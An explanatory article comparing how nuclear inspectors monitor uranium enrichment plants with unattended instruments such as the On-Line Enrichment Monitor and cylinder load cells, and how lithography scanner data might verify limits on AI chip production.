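# Inspector-owned instruments at enrichment plants and vendor data from lithography scanners

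## What is being compared, and why?

Nuclear safeguards let inspectors verify that a State uses its nuclear material and plants as it has declared. At uranium enrichment plants, inspectors do some of this work with instruments that record continuously when no inspector is present: gamma-ray detectors on gas pipes, load cells (electronic weight sensors) under cylinders, cameras and electronic seals. The inspectorate owns many of these devices and keeps them under its own seals, but it does not own the plant.

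Researchers have proposed verifying limits on advanced computer chips in a similar way, by monitoring lithography scanners, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. Scanners already generate a great deal of data, but the companies that build them and the factories that run them hold that data. No treaty covers scanners, and no international inspectorate has the right to enter a chip factory and count what its scanners do. The comparison is therefore between a working nuclear practice, backed by decades of agreements, and a proposed use for data that companies collect for their own reasons.

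### Enriching uranium

Natural uranium is almost all U-238. Only about 0.71 per cent is U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium weapons. Enrichment raises that share, and most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent U-235. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) classes uranium below 20 per cent U-235 as low-enriched and uranium at or above 20 per cent as highly enriched, the distinction that matters to inspectors. Weapon designers generally want uranium near 90 per cent.

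The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by mass. It uses uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which is solid at room temperature and turns to gas when gently heated. Natural fluorine has a single isotope, so any difference in mass between two UF6 molecules comes from the uranium, and that difference is under one per cent. A centrifuge spins the gas in a tall, thin rotor at very high speed. The heavier molecules crowd towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the axis slightly richer in U-235. Because one machine enriches the gas only slightly, operators connect many of them into cascades, where each stage passes its enriched stream up to the next and its depleted stream back down.

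The UF6 arrives in steel cylinders. At a feed station the operator heats a cylinder so that gas flows into the cascades, and at withdrawal stations the operator cools the two outgoing streams until they collect as solid in other cylinders. The enriched output is the product and the depleted output is the tails. Apart from a small amount that sticks to the inside of the equipment, everything that enters must leave in one stream or the other. With F, P and T for the masses of uranium in feed, product and tails, and x for the fraction of U-235 in each, two equations describe the plant:

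F = P + T

F·x(F) = P·x(P) + T·x(T)

If the product is at 4.5 per cent and the tails are at 0.25 per cent, each kilogram of product requires about 9.2 kilograms of natural feed and leaves about 8.2 kilograms of tails. An inspector who knows the three masses and the three enrichments can check whether an operator's books are physically possible. Safeguards at these plants therefore rely mainly on weighing and measuring enrichment.

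### What inspectors must detect

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, verifies compliance with the safeguards agreements that States conclude with it, mostly under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has its own safeguards system, which European Commission inspectors apply to civil nuclear material inside the European Union. Plants such as Georges Besse II in France have to accommodate both inspectorates.

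The IAEA's 2019 guide *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* lists three things that inspectors must detect in time: diversion of declared material, undeclared production of low-enriched uranium, and production above the declared enrichment.

Diversion means removing UF6 from the declared flow. Durst and colleagues give the threshold as 75 kilograms of U-235 in natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, which inspectors should be able to detect within a year. At 4.5 per cent enrichment, that much U-235 is contained in roughly two and a half tonnes of UF6, a little more than one standard product cylinder holds. Inspectors can easily notice a missing cylinder by counting. It is harder to notice small amounts taken from each of many cylinders, or from the flow itself, that add up to a significant total. The agency calls a falsification this small a bias defect, and only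 accurate measurement will reveal it.

Even good accounts do not reveal undeclared production. An operator could bring in unrecorded feed, enrich it to the plant's normal level, and ship the product out without recording it either. The declared feed, product and tails would still balance. To catch this, inspectors need evidence about the process, such as whether anyone has attached an extra cylinder, added a valve, or run more gas through the cascades than the operator declared.

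Production above the declared enrichment is the most urgent concern, because the result could be weapon material. For this case, the guidance from Durst and colleagues lowers the threshold to 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium and the time allowed to one month. The time is short because a large plant could do the work quickly. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. By the standard formula, producing a kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes about 208 units from natural uranium, with tails at 0.25 per cent, but about 46 from 4.5 per cent product, with tails at the natural level. Producing 25 kilograms of U-235 at 90 per cent enrichment from that product would therefore take some 1,300 units, or about eleven hours at a plant with a capacity of a million units a year. No operator could convert a whole commercial plant this directly, because the cascades would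 need re-piping or the gas would need several passes. But the IAEA warns that some plants could make the conversion faster than safeguards planners once assumed.

### Why instruments supplement visits

Inspectors check an enrichment plant's inventory once a year and usually return about once a month, and they also make unannounced visits. Under the model approach for centrifuge plants, the IAEA wants the whole flow of material to be available for verification and verifies at least 20 per cent of it, chosen at random. Since 1996 inspectors have also taken environmental samples inside the cascade halls, wiping up particles that would reveal enrichment above the declared level.

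That is a serious regime, but it still leaves most days unobserved. Stopping the plant to count its material would not help much, even if the operator could afford it, because far more material passes through in a year than is inside at any moment. Centrifuge designs are also commercially valuable and useful to anyone who wants to build a secret plant, so inspectors follow agreed routes through the cascade halls and may find sensitive equipment covered. An instrument fixed to one pipe can monitor it all year without anyone seeing the rotors. The IAEA's On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) does this for the enrichment of the gas.

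Cost is also a reason to use unattended instruments. The IAEA spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, across every kind of nuclear facility in the world. Its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a growing workload and strained budgets, and lists more effective and efficient safeguards for enrichment plants among the 17 capabilities for which the safeguards department most needs outside support. Unattended instruments free inspectors from routine recording, so they can spend their visits checking inventories and following up on anything unusual. Where a plant permits remote transmission, inspectors do not have to travel to collect the data, and the agency finds out sooner when a device is failing.

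In 2023 the IAEA maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities. That figure excludes unattended radiation detectors and load cells, for which there is only a loose upper bound. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists about 55,600 active items in the agency's asset registry, spread between its headquarters and 59 States, but the registry includes more than field instruments. The same document reports availability above 99.9 per cent for digital cameras, unattended monitoring systems, electronic seals and radiation-measuring systems in the year to June 2025. The agency defines availability as one minus the ratio of system failures to total system uses. This measures reliability, so a device could have perfect availability while pointed at the wrong pipe or receiving a false signal.

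The fleet of instruments is also still changing. That same year, the United States handed over to the agency an unattended system that measures both the enrichment and the mass of U-235 in UF6 cylinders at centrifuge plants.

### What a scanner does

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on thin discs of silicon called wafers. For each patterned layer, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and loads it into a scanner. The scanner directs light onto a mask carrying that layer's pattern, and its optics shrink the image, normally by a factor of four, and focus it on the film. The mask and wafer move in step so that a narrow band of light sweeps across one small field. The wafer then shifts and the scanner prints the next field, repeating this until it has covered the wafer. One full pass of a wafer through the scanner is called an exposure. Other machines then develop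 the film, etch the pattern into the material beneath and deposit new material on top, and the wafer returns for its next layer. An advanced chip needs dozens of these rounds.

Shorter wavelengths print finer detail. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners for advanced chips use light at 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5 nanometres. The largest AI processors have more than a hundred billion transistors, and the most economical way for fabs to pack them that densely is to print the finest layers with EUV. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the EUV scanners that commercial fabs depend on. DUV can partly substitute for EUV because a fab can split one fine pattern across several DUV exposures. Chinese fabs have made fairly advanced chips this way, though it takes more scanner time per wafer. A treaty that covered only EUV machines would miss those chips.

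If governments agreed to limit the production of AI chips, they would need a quantity to verify. Finished chips are small, numerous and easy to hide. Wafers are a better unit, and every wafer has to pass through scanners many times. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about sixty of the largest AI processors, including defective ones, so the number of wafers limits the number of chips. Dividing total exposures by the number each wafer needs gives the maximum number of wafers. If a process takes 20 EUV exposures per wafer, 100,000 EUV exposures amount to at most 5,000 complete wafers, and somewhat fewer if the fab had to strip and reprint some layers.

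The division works only if inspectors know which process the fab was running and which product it was printing. An exposure count alone does not distinguish an AI processor from a phone chip made on the same line.

Chipmaking and enrichment pose structurally similar monitoring problems. In both industries, a small number of expensive machines run day and night, the owner has good reasons to keep outsiders away from them, and the same equipment can serve permitted and forbidden production. The three detection goals also have rough counterparts. A fab could divert declared wafers to an undeclared customer. It could expose wafers that appear in no record, and the declared accounts would still balance, just as they do when a plant enriches secret feed. Or it could use wafers declared for ordinary chips to make AI processors above the agreed limit, which is the closest equivalent to enriching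 past the declared level. But nuclear inspectors can also rely on the conservation of uranium and the radiation it emits, which have no counterpart in a fab, since an exposed wafer carries a pattern but emits nothing that a detector outside the machine could pick up.

### Four sources of evidence

Inspectors who receive a reading have to ask who could have influenced it before it reached them. That depends largely on who owns the sensor and who handles its data, and there are four cases in this comparison.

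Inspector-owned instruments give the inspectorate the most control, because it chooses the device, seals it and holds the keys to the data. The inspectorate is still not fully independent of the operator, since the instrument runs on the plant's power, sits on the plant's pipes and is housed in a building the operator controls.

Two inspectorates, or an inspectorate and a State or operator, share the hardware or data of joint-use equipment under agreed conditions. State authorities have supplied the IAEA with surveillance cameras and associated hardware for such arrangements. Sharing saves money and space but gives another party some role in the instrument. Durst and colleagues therefore say that a system an operator shares with the IAEA must still allow the agency to verify independently.

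Operator data come from instruments that the plant or fab owns and runs for its own purposes. These are often the best instruments on the site. According to the IAEA, the most accurate way for inspectors to weigh a UF6 cylinder is to put it on the operator's accountancy scale. To guard against a doctored scale, they check its calibration independently, for example with check weights kept under seal. Inspectors sometimes give up a little independence for accuracy, or the reverse.

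Vendor data are the readings and records that a machine's manufacturer collects or holds. They are hard to place on the scale. A scanner manufacturer is a separate company from the fab under inspection and may have no wish to help it cheat, but the fab is also the manufacturer's customer, the data come from a machine on the fab's floor, and an inspectorate would own neither the sensor nor the record. Vendor data can therefore be more independent of the fab than the fab's own logs, but they give the inspector less control than any instrument under the inspectorate's seal. Of the four, only vendor data and operator data exist today for scanners.

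## How does an online enrichment monitor work?

The IAEA's On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) clamps to the outside of a pipe and calculates every few hours how enriched the gas inside is. It is a good test of how independent an inspector-owned instrument can be, because it needs the gas pressure, which may come from the operator's gauge.

### From gamma rays to enrichment

A large centrifuge plant groups its cascades into units of perhaps ten. The outputs of each unit run together into a header pipe, and OLEM goes on that pipe. By that point a pump has raised the gas pressure from a few Torr to a few tens of Torr (atmospheric pressure is 760 Torr), so there is more uranium in front of the detector. Operators are also less secretive about pressures here than further upstream. A plant with eight units would need up to 24 monitors to cover every feed, product and tails header, according to *A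 Robust Infrastructure Design for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant Unattended Online Enrichment*.

The detector is a sodium iodide crystal. When a gamma ray hits the crystal, it produces a flash of light whose brightness indicates the ray's energy. A little over half of U-235 decays release a gamma ray of 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV), and U-238 has no comparable emission at that energy. The monitor can therefore measure U-235 through the wall of a closed pipe by counting flashes near 186 keV.

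The signal is weak. In a pipe ten centimetres across, carrying gas at 4.5 per cent enrichment and 40 Torr, each centimetre of length contains about two milligrams of U-235, which emits fewer than a hundred of these gamma rays a second, in all directions. A heavy metal sleeve around the crystal, called the collimator, blocks much of the radiation from neighbouring pipes and cylinders.

OLEM needs both the count rate and the gas density to determine enrichment, because a doubled count rate could mean that the gas is twice as enriched or that there is twice as much of it. It calculates density from pressure and temperature, since density is proportional to pressure divided by absolute temperature. Sensors on the outside of the pipe measure the temperature, and an error of one degree changes the calculated density by only about 0.3 per cent. The pressure reading comes either from a dedicated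 IAEA sensor or from a device that picks up the signal of the operator's gauge.

March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues (2016), in *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe*, put the calculation in one line:

ε = K × (R − B) / ρ

Here ε is the enrichment, in per cent of U-235 by weight. R is the total count rate in an energy window around 186 keV, in counts per second, and B is the background, the part of that rate that does not come from the gas. ρ is the density of the UF6, in kilograms per cubic metre. K is a calibration constant that accounts for the width of the pipe, the thickness of its wall and the efficiency of the detector, so each type of pipe needs its own value.

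For a 1.5-inch stainless-steel pipe, March-Leuba and colleagues measured a K of about 0.2114 with one choice of energy window. Suppose the detector on such a pipe averages 22.03 counts a second, of which 5.00 are background, and the UF6 has a density of 0.80 kilograms per cubic metre, as it does at roughly 42 Torr and room temperature. The enrichment is then 0.2114 × 17.03 / 0.80, or 4.50 per cent.

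Radioactive decay is random, so the count has to run for a while. Ten minutes at that rate gives about 13,000 counts, with a random uncertainty of 0.9 per cent. Two hours gives about 158,000 counts and an uncertainty of 0.25 per cent. For product gas, a long enough count makes the counting error small, and most of the difficulty is in B and ρ. By comparison, NNSA's *OLEM* (2016), an explainer from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, gives a delay of up to three weeks for results from the alternative, gas samples.

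### Uranium on the pipe wall

UF6 reacts with traces of moisture and with the oxide on aluminium pipes, leaving a thin solid layer of uranium compounds on the wall. U-235 in this layer emits the same 186 keV gamma rays as U-235 in the gas, so better energy resolution in the detector cannot separate the two signals.

Researchers who examined the header pipes of a working centrifuge plant found that the layer grew by roughly 50 to 90 micrograms per square centimetre a year and reached about 650 in pipes used for up to seven years. These amounts are small, but the gas is so thin that the wall can hold a comparable amount of uranium. In a simulation with gas at 3 per cent enrichment and 40 Torr, a layer of 1,000 micrograms per square centimetre produced about 10 of the 35 counts recorded each second.

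OLEM's designers found a way to subtract the layer by using something that plants do anyway. At many modern plants, the pressure in a product or tails header drops sharply when the operator connects a cold, empty cylinder, then climbs again as the cylinder fills, perhaps from 10 to 50 Torr over ten hours. The gas signal climbs with it and the wall signal stays put. Plotted against density, the count rate should follow a straight line:

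R = B + (ε / K) × ρ

The height of the line at zero density is the background, and its slope gives the enrichment. Younkin, March-Leuba and Garner say this is what distinguishes OLEM from other monitors, because the instrument can calibrate itself without an external radiation source. It also does not require the operator to declare the enrichment.

The method assumes that neither the enrichment nor the deposit changes while a cylinder fills. It is also less accurate when the gas signal, R − B, is small, because the relative error in the enrichment equals the error in the background divided by R − B. In one simulated tails pipe, with gas at 0.2 per cent and a heavy deposit, the background was 1.31 counts a second. The gas added about 0.6 at 10 Torr and 2.8 at 50. An error of 0.05 in the background would therefore change the measured enrichment by about 8 per cent at the start of a cylinder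 and 2 per cent at the end. The IAEA allowed for some of this when it set its targets for total uncertainty at 1 per cent of the measured value for product, 2 per cent for feed and 3 per cent for tails.

At some plants, the pressure in the pipes hardly changes, so the line cannot be fitted. The software will instead accept a background supplied by the user. March-Leuba and colleagues describe how to calculate one from a single measurement, using B = R − ερ/K and a declared enrichment. The monitor's accuracy then depends on the declaration. If the operator declared 4.5 per cent when the gas was at 5.0, the calculation would include the extra counts in the wall background, and the monitor would keep reading 4.5 per cent while conditions stayed the same. Inspectors would need their own sample, analysed independently, to rule that out.

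China's online monitor, the UEOM-I, creates the pressure changes it needs. Liu, Lv and Ying (2016), in *Continuous measuring the enrichment of the tails in GCEPs by UEOM-I Type*, describe a chamber with a gamma-ray detector, a pressure gauge, a thermometer, and electromagnetic valves at the inlet and outlet. The monitor uses the valves to measure the same tails gas at different pressures, then solves for the background and the enrichment together. The measured tails enrichment had a relative standard deviation below 1.5 per cent in cycles of about three hours, and the calculated background was within one count per second of its true value. These are good results for tails, but the gas has to enter a chamber with valves, which is harder for a plant to accommodate than a box clamped to a pipe. Liu and Lv work at the China Institute of Atomic Energy and Ying at the Lanzhou enrichment plant,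 and they propose using the monitor with flow measurements to track a plant's total separative capacity.

### What the operator's gauge can change

OLEM's design assumed that the density would come from a pressure signal shared with the operator, according to *Acoustic Techniques for Density and Mass Flow in Enrichment Plants*, a conference paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. Enrichment is proportional to the net count rate divided by the density, so if the pressure gauge reads 2 per cent low, the calculated density is 2 per cent low and the calculated enrichment is too high, even if the IAEA's detector works perfectly. In the example above, a true enrichment of 4.50 per cent would be calculated as 4.50 / 0.98, or about 4.59 per cent.

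A plant with a capacity of a million separative work units a year can make about 145 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, with tails at 0.25 per cent. That product contains about 6,500 kilograms of U-235, so a 2 per cent error in measuring its enrichment amounts to 130 kilograms a year, well above the 75 kilograms that inspectors are supposed to detect.

An operator who wanted to cheat would prefer a gauge that reads high, since that makes the gas appear less enriched than it is. To pass off 5.0 per cent as 4.5, the gauge would have to read 11 per cent too high. For gas at 20 per cent, it would have to show 4.4 times the true pressure, so a real 42 Torr would appear as 187, which no inspector familiar with the plant would accept. However, the operator could also lower the real pressure to make the false reading look ordinary. Gas at 20 per cent and 10 Torr gives the same signal as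 gas at 4.5 per cent and 44 Torr, which is a normal pressure. The cylinders would then fill much more slowly than the reported pressure implied, so inspectors could detect the trick with a separate record of cylinder weights, but not with OLEM alone.

The straight-line fit would not reveal it either. If every pressure reading is too high by the same proportion, the points still fall on a straight line, and the line still gives the right background at zero density. Only the slope, which gives the enrichment, is wrong. A gauge that always reads 1 Torr too high is much less harmful, because it shifts the whole line sideways, which gives a false background but leaves the slope almost unchanged.

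Calibration in place helps to a degree. If inspectors determine K on the installed pipe, using the operator's gauge and their own analysed sample, any constant proportional error in the gauge cancels out. The measurement will still be wrong if the gauge later drifts or someone adjusts it. Sealing the cable doesn't prevent either, because it protects the signal only after it leaves the gauge.

A dedicated IAEA gauge would solve the problem, but installing one means opening the pipe, because a gauge has to touch the gas. Ramuhalli, Anheier and colleagues (2019), in *Final Report on the Viability of Acoustic Techniques for Density and Mass*, assume that operators will not allow new openings in the pipe to monitor the gas.

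### Earlier monitors

The problem results partly from OLEM's improvements on an earlier IAEA monitor, the Continuous Enrichment Monitor (CEMO), which did not need the operator's gauge. CEMO measured the gas's density by sending radiation from a radioactive source through the pipe. The denser the gas, the less radiation reached the far side. But such sources decay and need replacing, which made CEMO awkward to maintain. It was also installed on the output of each cascade, where the pressure is steady but very low. There it could show only whether the gas was above 20 per cent U-235, and could not measure enrichment well enough for accounting. A plant with eight units of ten cascades would have needed 80 monitors.

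The Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor (CHEM) was a portable instrument that inspectors carried to the pipe. Its collimator had a slit, and turning the slit 90 degrees changed how much of the signal came from the gas and how much from the deposit on the pipe wall. An inspector could then calculate each contribution without any change in pressure. Because a person had to turn the collimator, CHEM could not measure the gas between visits. Ely, Lebrun and colleagues (2014) write in *On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* that lessons from both instruments shaped OLEM.

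*A Gas-Phase UF6 Enrichment Monitor* (Strittmatter, 1982) describes a sodium iodide monitor for feed gas. For enrichments from 0.72 to 5.4 per cent, the monitor was accurate to better than 1 per cent of the measured value, and its results did not depend on the operating pressure. It reached a precision of 0.74 per cent in under 17 minutes of counting, but the gas in that measurement was at 700 Torr, about fifteen times the pressure in a modern product header.

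Los Alamos National Laboratory and the enrichment company Urenco later tried an X-ray tube in place of the radioactive source. Their presentation, *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP* (2012), describes a prototype at Urenco's plant at Capenhurst in England. The prototype was normally accurate to better than 1 per cent. The X-ray version was as accurate as the passive version, which relied on a pressure signal, and the team listed not needing the pressure measurement as an advantage. Some readings from the passive version jumped by about 2 per cent, perhaps because of clock errors, and the data analysis was slow and expensive.

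The IAEA deployed a passive instrument. In *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*, Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues (2016) list among its advantages that it needs no radiation source and that it sits outside the cascade halls, where it is easier to install and maintain. Both help an agency that has to keep equipment running in plants operated by others. The drawback is that the instrument has to infer gas density from pressure.

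### Measuring density with sound

The IAEA has asked for a way to measure gas density independently, from outside the pipe, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tried to provide one with ultrasound. A transducer on the pipe sends a pulse through the wall and into the gas, and a receiver picks up what comes through. The pulse's strength and arrival time depend partly on the gas's density. With measurements along and against the flow, the same equipment could also estimate the gas's speed.

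Industry already uses ultrasonic meters of this kind, but on much denser gas. The pressures in enrichment plants are about a hundred times lower than commercial instruments can handle, according to *UF6 Density and Mass Flow Measurements for Enrichment Plants using Acoustic Techniques*. Very little sound passes from a metal wall into such thin gas, and the sound that travels around the wall can mask the sound that crosses the pipe. Ramuhalli and colleagues had to damp the wall's vibrations, and they used machine learning to extract the density from signals that varied only slightly with it.

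They got a signal in still UF6 at 10 and 50 Torr, and measured the density with an uncertainty of 5 per cent in about five minutes. They thought an hour of measurement could reduce this to about 1 per cent, but did not have the money to check. They never tested the method on flowing UF6, because a suitable loop would have cost too much. They had hoped to use sulphur hexafluoride instead, but it absorbed too much of the sound, so they used dry air for the flow tests. They also put off studying wall deposits, which might interfere with the coupling between wall and gas.

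A 5 per cent uncertainty in density produces a 5 per cent uncertainty in enrichment, so a true enrichment of 4.5 per cent could be measured as anything from about 4.3 to 4.7 per cent. A pressure gauge that has not been tampered with is much more accurate, to within about half a per cent for the one in OLEM's design calculations. The acoustic method is not ready to replace the gauge, but it looks more useful as a check on it. With an uncertainty of 5 per cent, it would miss a 2 per cent bias in the gauge, but it would easily detect a reading 4.4 times too high, which an operator would need to disguise 20 per cent gas as 4.5 per cent.

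### Tests in pipes and in software

March-Leuba and colleagues tested OLEM's components at Oak Ridge National Laboratory over two weeks in August 2014. They circulated UF6 through a closed loop that included the 1.5-inch pipe, at enrichments of 0.71, 2.97, 4.62, 6.0 and 93.7 per cent. At each enrichment they raised or lowered the pressure in steps by adding or removing gas, and recorded a spectrum every ten minutes. Pressures across all the tests ranged from about 6 to 57 Torr.

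They also passed infrared light through the gas to confirm that it was UF6. A pressure gauge responds to every gas in the pipe, so impurities make the density of UF6 appear too high and the enrichment too low. Even in this carefully dried loop, some UF6 slowly reacted, probably with moisture, to form hydrogen fluoride. The amount was too small to affect the results, but a plant's pipes may be less clean.

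The team derived K from measurements of the 4.62 per cent gas at seven pressures and used the other enrichments to check it. The count rate rose in proportion to the density of U-235, as the formula requires. The uncertainty in K was between 1.3 and 2.6 per cent, depending on how the software separated the gamma-ray peak from its surroundings. For K = 0.2114 it was 2.3 per cent, which by itself would make a reading of 4.50 uncertain by about 0.10. A monitor that relied on these constants alone would miss the IAEA's 1 per cent target for product even with a perfect pressure signal.

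The team put the uncertainty of the pressure signal at about 1 Torr, which is 2 per cent of the reading at 45 Torr but 16 per cent at 6 Torr. This affected the 93.7 per cent gas most, because they had measured it only at low pressures, and they left it out of their main comparison. Even so, weapon-grade gas would be unmistakable at anything like a normal pressure, if that pressure were truthfully reported. At 15 Torr, the 93.7 per cent gas produced about 126 counts a second in the wider energy window, compared with 19 from the 4.62 per cent gas at three times the pressure.

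OLEM's developers also built a simulator, Virtual OLEM, for situations that are impractical to arrange in a working plant. It generates artificial spectra, pressures and temperatures and feeds them to the same analysis software. Its count rates were 5 to 7 per cent lower than those measured on an aluminium pipe at Oak Ridge for gas at enrichments of 0.71 and 6.0 per cent, and about 30 per cent lower at 0.2 per cent, where the detector recorded only a few counts a second. The developers suspected that they had not subtracted the background properly from the measured data.

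In the simulations, random error stayed well below the IAEA's targets when the pipe was clean and the pressure was high. With heavy deposits in the pipe, the targets were harder to meet during the early, low-pressure part of each cylinder, particularly for feed and tails. These figures include only random error, not errors from instrument drift or faulty calibration, which more counting would not remove.

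Sudden changes were harder to handle. When the background jumped tenfold, as it might if someone parked a cylinder next to the monitor, the calculated enrichment was at first much too high, then briefly too low, and took eight to ten hours to recover. A tenfold increase spread over five days, with the deposit growing fast, produced a false jump with every new cylinder. When the pressure varied by only 2.5 Torr, the estimated background rose and fell although the true background was constant.

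Averages can hide these episodes. March-Leuba and colleagues tested their own software on 100 hours of artificial data for gas at 5 per cent enrichment, with a background that stepped or oscillated, and obtained averages between 4.98 and 5.01 per cent. That is excellent for accounting, but an inspector watching for a short run of higher enrichment would care more about the individual readings, and would have to decide whether a spike came from enriched gas or a parked cylinder. The full spectrum helps somewhat. If someone tried to blind the detector with a foreign source such as caesium-137, a peak would appear at 662 keV, where uranium enrichment should not produce one.

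### OLEM since 2016

The IAEA installed the first OLEM at the Natanz enrichment plant in Iran in 2016. Lebrun and colleagues described that installation as several collection nodes, each consisting of one detector housing, its sensors and a small computer. Natanz is the only site named in the published accounts of the deployment.

The monitor has taken more work in practice than NNSA promised in its explainer that year, which described continuous results with very little human involvement. Analysts typically estimate the contribution of the wall deposits afterwards, according to Ely, Guerrero and colleagues' *Advancing The On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) Capability* (2021). Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026) adds that this estimate requires experts and that the uncertainty grows as deposits build up.

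Ramuhalli and colleagues wrote that OLEM in practice achieved an uncertainty of a few per cent over four or more hours, citing a 2018 private communication from James Ely, the physicist who had led the IAEA's work on the instrument. The figure is second-hand and vague, but Ely was in a position to know. An uncertainty of that size misses the 1 per cent target for product. It is easily small enough to tell 5 per cent gas from 20 per cent gas if the pressure signal can be trusted, but too large for any single reading to reveal a bias of 2 per cent.

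Ely now leads work at Pacific Northwest on a successor, the UF6 Gas Enrichment Sensor (UGES). It replaces the single sodium iodide crystal with an array of small cadmium-zinc-telluride detectors behind two kinds of collimator, so that some detectors receive relatively more radiation from the gas and others relatively more from the wall. This has the same effect as CHEM's rotating slit but doesn't need an operator. Los Alamos researchers had demonstrated a similar idea in *Multi-detector system approach for unattended uranium enrichment monitoring at gas centrifuge enrichment* (2018). UGES weighs less than 30 pounds (about 14 kilograms), roughly half as much as OLEM.

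In August 2025 the team visited an IAEA centre of excellence in the United Kingdom for a test of the prototype. In January 2026 the laboratory expected testing to continue for some months so that deposits could form in the pipes. If UGES works, it will measure the background continuously, without needing a pressure change or a declared enrichment. Its two collimators do not measure how much gas is in the pipe, so it will still need the gas density from another source.

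## What do load cells and flow measurements add?

OLEM measures the enrichment of gas in a pipe but not how much gas flows through. It would not reveal gas that the operator diverted upstream of it. Cylinder weights and flow rates supply that amount, so inspectors can check whether all the uranium that entered a plant came out.

### Weighing cylinders at the stations

A load cell is usually a piece of metal that deforms slightly under a weight, which changes the electrical resistance of gauges bonded to it. Garner and Whitaker describe a typical modern feed or withdrawal station in *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Weight Data*. Four load cells support the cylinder, and an indicator combines their signals into one weight for the plant's control system. Operators install load cells for their own reasons, such as to avoid overfilling, which is dangerous because UF6 expands when it melts.

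Accountancy scales are separate from the process equipment, and the operator weighs each disconnected cylinder on them before and after it is filled or emptied. Whitaker (2019), in *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics*, a training manual for IAEA inspectors, puts the error in the net weight of UF6 below 0.05 per cent, or about 6 kilograms for a full feed cylinder holding 12.5 tonnes. Garner and Whitaker expect station load cells to be uncertain by 9 kilograms for the large feed and tails cylinders and 1.8 kilograms for the smaller product cylinders. These uncertainties are not much larger than those of the scales, but load cells also weigh whatever is attached to the cylinder, including hoses and frost. Unlike the scales, they record the weight throughout the period between the two weighings.

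When a feed cylinder arrives, the recorded weight jumps from zero to nearly 15 tonnes. It stays constant for several hours while the operator connects hoses and removes light gases, then falls for about three and a half days. It levels off just above the weight of the empty cylinder, since up to 23 kilograms of residue may remain, and drops to zero when the cylinder leaves. The weight of a product cylinder rises over about five days, and that of a tails cylinder over about four.

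Inspectors can count the jumps in the load cell readings and compare them with the operator's cylinder records. The slope of the readings gives the flow rate. For example, a product cylinder that gains 2,160 kilograms of UF6 in five days is filling at 18 kilograms an hour. A false pressure reading could disguise 20 per cent gas as 4.5 per cent, but inspectors would detect it because the flow rate would be lower than the reported pressure implies.

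These slopes also reveal how productive the plant is, which operators regard as commercially sensitive, so they may want inspectors to receive fewer readings. Garner and Whitaker simulated the effect of fewer readings at a plant with a capacity of 4,000 tonnes of separative work a year (tSWU/year; a tonne is 1,000 separative work units). With one reading a day, inspectors would often miss the true full or empty weight, and the annual accounts would be wrong by 3,563 kilograms of U-235. The error fell to 83 kilograms with a reading every four hours, 8 kilograms with one every two hours, and zero with hourly readings.

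That assumed the hoses weighed nothing. With 7-kilogram hoses, even hourly readings gave errors of about 77 kilograms of U-235 a year in both feed and product, each more than the 75 kilograms that inspectors must be able to detect. The two errors nearly cancelled in the balance, but relying on that would be unwise. Garner and Whitaker suggest an extra reading whenever the station door opens or closes, which would capture the important weights without a detailed record of production.

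The load cells usually belong to the plant, so inspectors have to get station weights from the operator, as they do at Georges Besse II. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) lists a load-cell system for weighing cylinders among the IAEA's own equipment. But portable load cells are relatively imprecise, and the agency relies mainly on operators' weighing systems to measure total uranium.

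### Checking that the uranium balances

The two balance equations for feed (F), product (P) and tails (T) assume that the amount of uranium inside the plant stays the same. If the uranium held there rises by ΔH, and the U-235 by ΔH235, the equations become:

F = P + T + ΔH

F·x(F) = P·x(P) + T·x(T) + ΔH235

When the amount held is steady, the last terms vanish and the product is:

P = F × (x(F) − x(T)) / (x(P) − x(T))

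Suppose an operator feeds 1,000 kilograms of uranium at 0.711 per cent and separates it into product at 4.5 per cent and tails at 0.25 per cent. The product is 1,000 × 0.461 / 4.25, or about 108.5 kilograms, which leaves 891.5 kilograms of tails. Now suppose the operator also feeds in 50 unrecorded kilograms of natural uranium, which the plant separates in the same way.

| | Uranium, honest run (kg) | U-235, honest run (kg) | Uranium, with hidden feed (kg) | U-235, with hidden feed (kg) |
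|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded feed | 1,000.0 | 7.11 | 1,000.0 | 7.11 |
| Product | 108.5 | 4.88 | 113.9 | 5.13 |
| Tails | 891.5 | 2.23 | 936.1 | 2.34 |
| Outputs minus recorded feed | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 0.36 |

If inspectors weigh everything that comes out, they find 50 kilograms more uranium than was recorded going in. If the operator hides the extra 5.4 kilograms of product but sends the extra tails to the usual cylinders, the surplus is still 44.6 kilograms. The surplus disappears only if the operator hides the extra tails too. Inspectors therefore need weights from every station and some assurance that there are no other stations.

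The second equation catches substitutions that leave the weight unchanged. If the operator replaced 100 kilograms of product with 100 kilograms of tails, total uranium would still balance, but 4.25 kilograms of U-235 would be missing.

### Measurement error and material in the plant

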